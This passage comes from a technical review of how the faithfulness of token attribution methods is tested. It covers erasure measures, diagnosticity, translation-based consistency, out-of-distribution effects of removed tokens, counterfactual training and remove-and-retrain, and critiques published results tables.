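| Gradient-times-input, mean | 57.0 / 47.1 / 49.5 | 64.5 / 62.1 / 43.6 | 55.5 / 64.5 / 48.7 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 | 37.1 / 31.6 / 38.0 | 50.2 / 49.2 / 36.0 | 37.0 / 35.9 / 36.8 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 / 54.3 / 54.7 | 69.0 / 59.9 / 45.0 | 52.2 / 61.2 / 48.7 |
| LIME | 48.1 / 56.2 / 51.9 | 59.0 / 59.1 / 44.4 | 42.2 / 65.8 / 55.0 |
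| Shapley sampling | 56.1 / 51.8 / 51.1 | 65.8 / 59.7 / 44.1 | 53.0 / 64.7 / 54.0 |
| Random (one score per dataset) | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On e-SNLI and the tweets, the gradient and the L2 form of gradient-times-input did far better than random masking on every architecture. The mean form of gradient-times-input did no better than random masking with BERT on e-SNLI (57.0 against 56.1). The two forms of the gradient scored almost the same, probably because the software took absolute values before averaging.

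Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But dividing every score by the same number cannot change their ranking. Positive and negative products can change it by cancelling in the sum, but this doesn't explain the poor results of occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which give each word a single number from the start. These three methods and the mean form of gradient-times-input all produce signed scores. In all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, every unsigned score in the table beat every signed one.

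With BERT on film reviews, masking words in the order given by occlusion hurt performance less (69.0) than masking them at random (49.3). This is the opposite of what one would expect, since a signed ranking leaves words that oppose the explained class until last. An uninformative ranking would have matched random masking, so this one must have put useful words late. Scores computed for the wrong class or sorted in the wrong direction would have that effect, but the paper does not explain the result.

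The gradient's advantage over LIME on the masking test conflicts with ERASER and with Zhou and Shah's experiment, where LIME generally beat the gradient. Part of the difference may come from measuring correct answers instead of probabilities. In a separate test by Atanasova and colleagues, LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling best indicated the model's confidence. Their poor results on the masking test seem a weak reason to prefer gradients. The evidence that the gradient beats random masking on short texts is stronger, since the advantage is large and appears on all three architectures.

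The film reviews provide no such support. With BERT and the CNN, the best methods in the table scored about the same as random masking, and scores varied by 5 to 9 points between copies of the model. The LSTM's scores look better, but it was a poor classifier, with an F1 of 0.57, so the area under its curve was bound to be small. Because the paper gives only one random score for all three architectures, we cannot tell how much the attributions contributed. Atanasova and colleagues did not test IG.

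### Diagnosticity: testing the measures

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested the faithfulness measures instead of the attributions. They started from cases where the measures disagreed. In one example, two measures ranked four explanations of a classifier's output for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked the explanation from LIME last and the one from word omission, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone, first. A measure based on how many words must be removed before the predicted class changes ranked LIME first and word omission last.

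To decide between measures, they defined **diagnosticity**: the probability that a measure $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Write $u \succ v$ if explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if $F$ scores it as more faithful. Then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Estimating this requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, but nobody can know this. Chan and colleagues therefore assumed that an explanation computed from the model is very likely to be more faithful than random numbers. For each pair, they chose a text at random and produced one explanation with a method chosen at random from six: LIME, word omission, the gradient (mean or L2) and IG (mean or L2). The other explanation gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier (BERT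 or a CNN) and dataset (short film-review sentences, full film reviews or news articles).

The table gives diagnosticity in percent, averaged over the datasets, and the average number of times the model has to run to score one explanation.

| Measure | What it records | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
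| Monotonicity | Correlation of scores with probability as tokens return, least important first | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation | Correlation of each token's score with the effect of removing it alone | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of tokens removed before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top token changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

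Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages. But monotonicity's average was only slightly lower, and it ranked first in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The better argument for comprehensiveness and sufficiency is that they require far fewer runs of the model.

The most-informative-token measure's diagnosticity of 8.1% is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mainly because of ties. Removing one token seldom changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. In Zhou and Shah's results for a RoBERTa classifier, for example, removing the top token changed the class in 16.9% of texts with IG and in 3.4% with random scores. If these events were independent, the measure would favor IG in about 16% of pairs, favor the random scores in about 3%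 and leave the rest tied. Its diagnosticity would then be only 16%, although it would be right in about 85% of the untied pairs.

Small changes to a measure can also reverse its results. Zhou and Shah tested a relative of monotonicity that also adds words from least to most important, but checks only whether the probability rises with each addition, ignoring the size of the attribution scores. Random explanations did best, at 0.599, compared with 0.521 for the gradient, 0.468 for IG and 0.342 for LIME. This is probably because a good ranking adds the important words last, so the probability barely moves for most of the sequence and then jumps, while a random order adds the evidence more steadily. Chan and colleagues' version does not penalize the late jump in the same way because the attribution scores are also highest at the end.

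### How much follows from beating random scores

Random scores ignore both the text and the model, so a measure could distinguish them from real attributions without testing faithfulness. For example, a measure that favored any explanation with adjectives near the top would probably have high diagnosticity for sentiment classifiers without using the model, because real attributions tend to rank adjectives highly and random scores do not. Developers usually have a harder question, such as whether IG is more faithful than the gradient on their model. They cannot infer from a diagnosticity of 77% against random scores how often comprehensiveness would correctly identify the more faithful of two such methods.

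Diagnosticity also relies on the assumption that the computed explanation in each pair is more faithful than the random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$. Two measures can be off in opposite directions, so their order is certain only if the gap between them is at least $2\varepsilon$. With BERT, comprehensiveness leads sufficiency by 3.1 percentage points, so the order is guaranteed only if at least about 98.5% of the computed explanations are more faithful than random numbers. That is a demanding requirement, because gradients can be zero for a word that the model uses. Chan and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

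The choice of explanations may also favor erasure. Word omission and LIME both compute their scores from altered texts, so comprehensiveness would probably rate them above random scores whether or not erasure is a good guide to the model's reasoning.

These two sources supplied about a third of the pairs, which limits how much they can have inflated the result. Even if comprehensiveness had ranked all their explanations above the random alternatives, it would still have had to do the same for about 65% of the gradient and IG explanations to reach its average of 76.7% with BERT. So it does detect something in gradient attributions that random scores lack. But this bias could account for its lead over other measures. Results by source would settle the question, but Chan and colleagues do not report them.

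In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of punctuation marks with random labels, so the marks and their positions carried no information about the label for the models to learn. An unbiased attribution should put its top score in each position equally often. They measured departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. With BERT, the gradient scored 0.44 and the five other methods scored between 0.23 and 0.31. Yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods and did not show the gradient to be worse.

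Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures cannot detect such biases in models that failed to learn their task. The near-zero scores are correct, since removing one mark made little difference to the output, but they can leave a ranking driven largely by position undetected. Chan and colleagues' classifiers all had F1 scores of at least 0.80, so their results do not show how reliable measures are when applied to weak models.

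A more demanding design replaces the random explanation with a plausible but wrong one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for explanations that language models write in words. They edited facts stored in a model to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version answers no because its edited fact is that she is a researcher, and the other because its edited fact is that she is a lawyer. Each reason is a faithful explanation of one version's answer and a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the other's.

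None of the seven measures in their study beat 50% by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did so in five of the eight task-model combinations. These measures are not token-erasure tests, so the result is not direct evidence about comprehensiveness, but it shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The study also confirms the problem with ties. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no verdicts with changes in probability, diagnosticity rose on every task for all four measures they compared, in one case from 3% to 75%. A similar study of token attributions could pair a model's attribution with that of another model that gives the same answer for a different reason.

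### Translation instead of erasure

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoided erasure because it produces texts unlike those the model learned from. They relied instead on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs, and used translations of the same text as the similar inputs.

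The test gives a multilingual model an English text and its translation, and computes an attribution for each. A separate program matches the words of the two texts. If several words match one English word, the test adds their scores, so it compares the sum for the German "20" and "Uhr" with the score of "8pm". The result is the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, averaged over texts and over four languages (Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French).

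Zaman and Belinkov trained three copies each of two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ran both the translation test and ERASER's measures on all six copies, and the table shows the averages. The L2 forms of gradient-times-input and IG discard the sign of the attributions, which the mean forms keep, so the L2 form of IG loses the completeness property.

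| Score | Cross-lingual correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| IG, mean | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| IG, L2 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.289 |
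| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Embedding size, L2 | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 |

Both tests rank the L2 forms of gradient-times-input and IG above the mean forms, but they order the L2 forms differently. The gradient ranks behind both gradient-times-input and IG on the translation test but narrowly ahead of both on comprehensiveness. The sharpest reversal is in the results for XLM-R alone, where the mean form of IG had the highest comprehensiveness of all thirteen scores in the study, at 0.353, but a cross-lingual correlation of only 0.190, compared with 0.628 for the L2 form. With mBERT, the mean form of IG had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness, so a developer using erasure would draw opposite conclusions about it from two models trained for the same task.

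Zaman and Belinkov point out that the standard deviation across methods was 0.25 for the translation test but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the differences between methods in erasure tests. These standard deviations are not directly comparable, because the translation test is scored in units of correlation and the erasure tests in units of probability. It is better to compare the gaps between methods with how much each score varies between copies of the same model. Many of the gaps in comprehensiveness are no larger than this variation, while the main gaps in the translation test are many times larger. This supports their view that erasure was imprecise here, but it does not show that unnatural inputs were the cause.

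A test can also reliably measure something other than faithfulness. The method in the last row of the table scores each token by the length of its embedding, which is the same whichever class the model predicts. Yet its cross-lingual correlation of 0.697 was the second highest in the study. Words and their translations evidently have embeddings of similar relative length, and any score that is stable across languages does well on this test, even if it is unrelated to the prediction.

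This also casts doubt on the winner, the L2 form of gradient-times-input. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so some of that stability can come from the embedding's length. How much of the 0.720 is due to that length is unknown. Comprehensiveness also failed to detect the problem with embedding size, ranking it above IG, but sufficiency gave it the worst average of all thirteen scores.

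### Ju and colleagues' objections

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that the standard ways of evaluating attributions rest on faulty inferences. One is treating human annotations as the right answer, which Jacovi and Goldberg had also rejected. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and when they deleted the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful attribution for those cases might well give the question no weight, and human annotators would mark it wrong.

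One objection to erasure tests is that they are themselves attribution methods. An erasure test deletes a word and records the change in output, which is how leave-one-out (also called word omission) computes its scores. Comparing an attribution with the effect of deletion would then measure how similar two methods are, and which attribution method scored best would depend on how the tester removes words.

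To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg averages over words that BERT considers likely in the same place, and HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing the other words with padding tokens. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced by likely words | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
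| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method won the test that most resembled it. The paper concludes that researchers should not use such tests to compare attributions quantitatively.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the replacement function can change which method ranks first when scores are close. Marg's lead over leave-one-out in the middle column is only 0.013, and the paper reports no spread. Changing the replacement function alone did not move HEDGE out of last place. HEDGE ranked first only when Ju and colleagues also switched from altering the important words to altering the unimportant ones, which makes the test closer to one of sufficiency.

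None of the three methods uses gradients, so the experiment does not show how much the objection affects comparisons among gradient attributions. Neither the gradient nor gradient-times-input deletes anything. IG is more closely related to erasure because its scores add up to the effect of replacing every word with the baseline. A test that replaces words with zero vectors may therefore favor IG with a zero baseline.

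The objection applies most strongly to the study by Chan and colleagues, who presumed that word omission, among other explanations, was faithful. It fits the results of Atanasova and colleagues poorly. If similarity to the test decided the outcome, occlusion should have done well when they masked words, but it often did worse than random masking.

Zhou and Shah draw the opposite lesson from the same observation. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, one should use the best ordering that their beam search finds. Such an ordering could exploit quirks of the measure, so they checked it on measures that the search had not used. With that ordering, the predicted class changed after removing 25% of the words on average, compared with 28% for LIME, 40% for IG, 55% for the gradient and 72% for random scores. The ordering therefore also did well on a related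 test, but all of these tests delete words, so the result doesn't address the objection that a different replacement function might favor a different method.

That complaint doesn't apply to Zaman and Belinkov's design, which removes nothing, but another of Ju and colleagues' objections does. When an attribution changes between two similar texts, the method may be unreliable, or the model may have used different words in each text. In the second case, a faithful attribution should change, but a consistency test would penalize it for changing.

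To show that this happens, Ju and colleagues built a sentiment classifier in two parts. One part selects about 20% of the words, and the other sees only those words, so the classification can depend only on the selected words. They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each text with synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the predicted class but changed the selection as much as possible. For 32% of the texts, they found a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word.

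They searched for the worst case, and ordinary translations should be less extreme. Still, Zaman and Belinkov's own results suggest that the problem is real. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was about 0.4 for French and Spanish but only 0.14 for Thai, and it rose with the model's accuracy in the language. The attribution methods were the same for every language, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the model handling poorly learned languages differently. Even in the four main languages, accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points lower than in English, so the model must have given different answers to at least that share of the translated pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg's principle does not require similar explanations when the outputs differ.

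Ju and colleagues suggest using models that are more robust to small changes and excluding low-confidence predictions. For the translation test, one could also keep only pairs with the same prediction in both languages. These steps would make a faithful attribution less likely to fail, but they would not stop an attribution based on embedding size from passing. Preventing that requires a test in which the attribution has to change when the basis for the model's prediction changes.

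## Hase, Xie and Bansal's experiment: erased text is out-of-distribution

Erased text is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from the complete texts the model was trained on, so training did not shape the model's output on it. Zaman and Belinkov suspected that unnatural inputs made comprehensiveness and sufficiency imprecise, but they did not show this. Hase, Xie and Bansal studied the problem directly in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They compared five replacement functions, trained models to handle missing tokens, and measured how attributions scored with and without that training.

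### Lost information or strange input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much unfamiliar input can reduce a model's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it. Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new model on the altered data.

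Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, the cause of the change in output is not ambiguous. The tester replaced some features and the output changed, so the replacement caused the change. Asking what the output would have been if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

One of Hooker and colleagues' examples supports this reply. They fitted a linear model to 16 features that shared a source of noise, only four of which carried information about the answer. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the model's accuracy fell quickly, whereas retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed. Hooker and colleagues took this as a failure of testing without retraining. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to the uninformative features too, because it can use them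 to cancel the noise in the informative ones. Removing them lowered accuracy because the model was using them, even though the task could be solved without them.

Sarpong and Commey go too far when they read the photograph experiment as showing that out-of-distribution input can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Random removal also produces out-of-distribution input, so if that were the whole explanation, attributions should do no better than the random baseline. On short texts, gradients clearly do better. However, the baseline is an imperfect control, because removing a sentence's content words may take it further from the training distribution than removing the same number of random words.

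### What people expect a score to reflect

Hase and colleagues base their own objection on what people expect. Someone who hears that a token was important to a model assumes that this reflects what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar input, they argue, the output depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies that come from its design and training settings. Importance scores and faithfulness measures computed from such outputs therefore do not mean what people take them to mean. Hase and colleagues call them "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

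Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Erasing any word by replacing it with a mask token leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appears in the dictionary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two copies trained with different seeds both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05 for the first copy and 0.75 for the second, even if the copies agree about every word in the dictionary.

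The example is weaker than it looks, because BERT's pretraining already included mask tokens, with the task of predicting the words they hid. The token is new only to the sentiment training. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed also affects outputs on ordinary text, so masked text differs only in how much the seed affects them, and they don't measure that difference.

Their claim about expectations is also not based on a survey. A developer repairing a particular model may want to know about its accidental behavior as well as what it learned, but only if that behavior affects real texts. The model's response to a lone mask token may not affect any, so a narrower form of the objection still holds.

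Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) provide evidence in *Robust Infidelity* that similar models can respond very differently to erased text. They ranked tokens by IG and replaced them one at a time with an unknown-word token until the predicted class changed. BERT and RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. Yet RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Since about 91% of the comments are harmless, BERT must have classified many harmless comments as toxic once enough words were replaced.

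One of their film-review examples shows how this can distort a test. For "The beautiful images and solemn words", IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing these three words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but replacing more words raised it again, to 94.8% when only "words" was left. The predicted class never changed, so a measure that counts removals until the class changes would give IG the worst possible score, even though it had ranked the most important words highest.

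Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of complete and masked texts. In film-review sentences averaging about 12 tokens, masking only two tokens produced representations far from those of ordinary sentences. BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than their initial weights, but Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that differed only in those weights got very different erasure scores. They too warn against using such scores to compare models.

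### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Models can also be very confident about text that makes no sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score as long as the model's answer stayed the same. (In their experiments, this score selected the same words as removing each word in turn.) Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After the procedure cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

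A beam search for the shortest possible remnants cut reading-comprehension questions to 2.3 words on average. In SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from which e-SNLI derives, it cut the second sentence to 1.5 words. People could no longer do the tasks properly with the reduced text. Their F1 score on the reading questions fell from 81 to 32, and given a choice between a reduced question and random words from the original, they preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

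An attribution that ranked "did" first would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score for keeping the whole question. This does not prove that the attribution is unfaithful, because the model still had the paragraph and may have needed little from the question.

The important words also change as the text gets shorter, which is a stronger reason for doubt. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step, judged by the effect of removing it. After one other word was removed, it became the least important. The model may therefore give the same answer for a fragment as for the full text, but for different reasons.

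Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They fine-tuned their models to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary reading questions went from 77.4 to 78.0, and the average reduced question grew to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such effect.

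One of Feng and colleagues' results counts against Hase and colleagues' claim about seeds and priors. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences, 50 from each of the three classes, to a model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the original model in 81.3% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. The two models had evidently learned similar responses to these fragments. This is easy in SNLI because the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer even without the first, so a strange fragment can still contain a cue that both models learned from the data.

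### Five ways to remove a token

How strange an erased text is also depends on the replacement function. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- **Attention masking** blocks the model's attention to a token, while the other tokens keep their positions.
- **Mask token** puts the model's special mask token in its place.
- **Deletion** takes the token out and closes the gap, which shifts the positions of later tokens.
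- **Zero vector** sets the token's embedding to zeros.
- **Sampled words** fill the gap with words that a language model considers likely there, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over ten samples.

Hase, Xie and Bansal trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different seeds, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews. They hid a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. Because they hid the same tokens with each replacement, they attributed the differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the replacements were.

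Attention masking and mask tokens disturbed the models least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa. Several of the experiments described earlier used the more disruptive functions. Arras and colleagues set embeddings to zero, and Zhou and Shah deleted words because that was common practice.

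Sampled words often scored more than 10 points below the best function, but this comparison was unfair. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues hid ten random selections of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. For sampled words they used only one selection, to save time, so the prediction drew on far less of the text. With 80% of the tokens hidden, the probability that a given token is visible is 20% in a single selection and $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, in at least one of ten.

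A sampled word can also be evidence for the wrong label. If the language model replaces "great" with "dull", the text is still natural, and the classifier should change its answer. Low accuracy in such cases doesn't mean that the input was unfamiliar to the classifier.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a later study of generative models, supports using natural replacements. It replaced tokens by having a generator write an altered but fluent text. The results were consistent across different generators, while results from other token replacements were not.

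Other recent work has kept the simpler functions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking because it leaves token positions unchanged. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a family of gradient-based attributions, erased tokens with zero vectors, then repeated its whole benchmark with padding tokens. On LLaMA and Qwen models, its methods kept their ranking relative to the baselines. So a disruptive replacement function doesn't necessarily change which method scores best, although Ju and colleagues showed that it can when scores are close. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly advises comparing attributions only under identical replacements.

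### Training a model to expect missing tokens

Training a model on erased text, so that such text becomes familiar, is an alternative to finding a less disruptive replacement for the erased tokens. Hase and colleagues' "counterfactual training" adds to every batch a copy of each text with its original label and 50 to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. Compared with standard training, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets (from 85.84% to 85.08% on SNLI) and raised accuracy on erased texts by up to 22.9 points.

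The differences between replacement functions almost vanished. The only clear one left was that, with 80% of tokens hidden, zero vectors were still 2.23 points worse than attention masking. Because the training did not restore any hidden tokens, this is good evidence that the functions had differed mainly in how unfamiliar they were to the models.

Hase and colleagues keep the original label when they train on erased text, even though "The movie is great" is no longer positive without "great". They argue that a model trained this way learns that evidence may be missing. "The movie is" will appear with both labels, so the model does best by giving probabilities that match the remaining evidence. Feng and colleagues instead trained to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the remnants their procedure produced, even where a remaining word was a useful clue.

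Training matches testing only approximately, because Hase and colleagues hid random tokens in training, while an attribution hides particular ones. They tried training on real attributions, but these took a lot of computation and kept changing as the model changed. The training copies also kept 5 to 50% of the tokens, the same levels they used to measure sufficiency. To measure comprehensiveness they kept 50 to 95%, so most of those inputs were still of a kind the model had not seen.

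More practically, counterfactual training produces a new model, so it cannot explain one already in use. Later work, including *F-Fidelity* (2024), instead fine-tunes a model for the test. Hsia and colleagues doubt that any such remedy is enough, because removing the distribution problem answers one objection to the measures without showing that they can be trusted.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They train a single linear layer that takes the logits for an erased input and predicts the class the model chose for the complete input. They tested this on medical images, tables and exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B for the exam questions. Erasure had shifted how often the models predicted each class, and the linear layer reduced this shift, often by more than retraining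 did. Sridhar and colleagues infer that the distortion is often superficial.

That inference is about averages, but a ranking of tokens depends on individual texts. A model can predict each class with the right overall frequency and still respond oddly to a particular erased text. Sridhar and colleagues tested the effect on explanations only with LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from altered inputs, so their results don't show how the correction would change the scores of gradient attributions.

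### Integrated gradients against random search

Hase and colleagues then measured how well different methods scored on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with attention masking as the replacement function. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. IG used 498 forward and 498 backward passes, with a row of mask tokens as its baseline. Random search scored random selections of tokens on the measure being tested and kept the best.

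The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better), in percentage points and averaged over ten copies of BERT.

| Dataset | IG, standard training | Random search, standard training | IG, counterfactual training | Random search, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.01 / 43.76 | 87.36 / −1.54 | 43.22 / 32.91 | 84.63 / 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 16.80 / 20.78 | 55.78 / −0.58 | 12.20 / 9.05 | 31.62 / −2.51 |
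| Evidence Inference | 26.51 / 1.22 | 42.81 / −17.05 | 20.87 / −2.98 | 26.48 / −12.69 |
| FEVER | 17.81 / 9.72 | 32.47 / −1.51 | 13.69 / 4.99 | 18.84 / −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 15.53 / 13.19 | 35.29 / −7.42 | 11.84 / 4.66 | 22.19 / −5.97 |

IG lost every comparison to random search, which is a stronger method than the random baseline of the earlier experiments. The baseline uses a single random ordering, while random search tries many candidates and picks the one that scores best on the evaluation measure itself. On short texts, this comes close to trying every possible selection. At the strictest level of sufficiency, for example, only two tokens of a 24-token text are kept, so there are just 276 possible pairs. Hase and colleagues tried every selection for the 500 shortest SST-2 test sentences. The best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29, and random search reached 56.11.

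The table therefore shows how far IG falls short of a near-optimal score, but not whether IG beats chance. Random search also had a separate budget for each of the four removal levels, while IG used a single ranking for all four. This advantage made little difference on SNLI, where random search still scored 86.10 and −1.34 with a quarter of the budget.

The comparison with LIME is stronger evidence against IG, because LIME, like IG, produces only one set of scores. With standard training on SNLI, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 82.18 and a sufficiency of 20.00, both far better than IG's. LIME had some advantage, though, because it used the same attention masking as the test, while IG used mask tokens.

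The plain gradient did worse still on SNLI, at 7.08 and 59.41. But Hase and colleagues reduced each derivative to a single number by summing its entries instead of taking a norm. That sum measures what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same small amount, which has no obvious meaning for a word, so the result is little evidence of how gradient norms would perform.

Counterfactual training narrowed the gap between IG and random search in all ten comparisons. On SNLI, the gap in sufficiency shrank from 45.3 points to 17.5. IG's comprehensiveness also rose as a share of random search's on every dataset, from 39% to 51% on SNLI and from 55% to 73% on FEVER, so smaller scores overall do not fully explain the narrowing. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make the measures easier to optimize, because a search can more easily find a selection that pushes the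 model's confidence to 0 or 1. If so, part of random search's lead came from the model's odd responses to unfamiliar inputs. But the training also changes how a model uses its evidence, and the table can't separate the two effects.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs that their own beam search was exploiting such oddities. They reasoned that if a ranking scored well because of flukes, a slight reshuffle should lower its score quickly, since each fluke depends on exactly which words have already been erased. When they added random noise to the ranks, the beam search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods, but it remained higher even after many words had changed places.

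Hase, Xie and Bansal also ran a test that does not use erasure to judge attributions. They gave film reviews random labels and inserted a word that matched the label, such as "terrible" or "excellent", so that a newly trained model could do well only by using that word. Beam search ranked the inserted word first every time. IG did so in 82% of cases when both classes had inserted words, and in 60% when only one class did. When whole sentences were inserted, beam search again found more of the inserted words than IG, although the plain gradient beat beam search in one of the two versions. So, at least on models like these, beam search's advantage over IG is not just an artifact of the measure it optimizes.

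Zhou and Shah recommend using their search in place of an attribution method, and speed is no great obstacle to doing so. The search took 4.4 seconds on their sentences, about as long as LIME. Hase and colleagues also recommend a search, which starts from ten random selections and improves each by swapping kept tokens for hidden ones. It was the only method in their study that consistently beat random search.

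Hase and colleagues discuss an objection from De Cao and others, who imagine a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set of tokens would return a single 8, because the answer stays the same when everything else is removed, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that if the best solution to a problem is unsatisfying, the fault lies in the problem statement rather than the search. By the same reasoning, IG's low scores show only that it is poor at finding the tokens that best preserve or change an output, which may not be all the tokens the model used to produce it.

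## Remove and retrain, and its recursive version for text

Hase, Xie and Bansal hid random tokens during training. In remove and retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues instead remove the features that an attribution scored highest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Use it to compute attribution scores for every example in the training set and the test set.
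3. In every example, replace the top-scored 10% of features with an uninformative value (for photographs, the average color).
4. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Do this five times and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the features, using the scores from step 2 each time.

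If the attribution ranked informative features first, accuracy should fall further than it does when the tester replaces the same share of features at random.

### Gradients against random removal in images

Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three photo datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy after they replaced 90% of the pixels and retrained the network. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution. The last column gives results for a variant that averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image.

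| Collection | Original images | Random | Gradient | IG | Squared, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general) | 76.68 | 63.53 | 66.75 | 68.20 | 11.09 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 66.65 | 38.12 | 56.08 | 60.30 | 12.40 |
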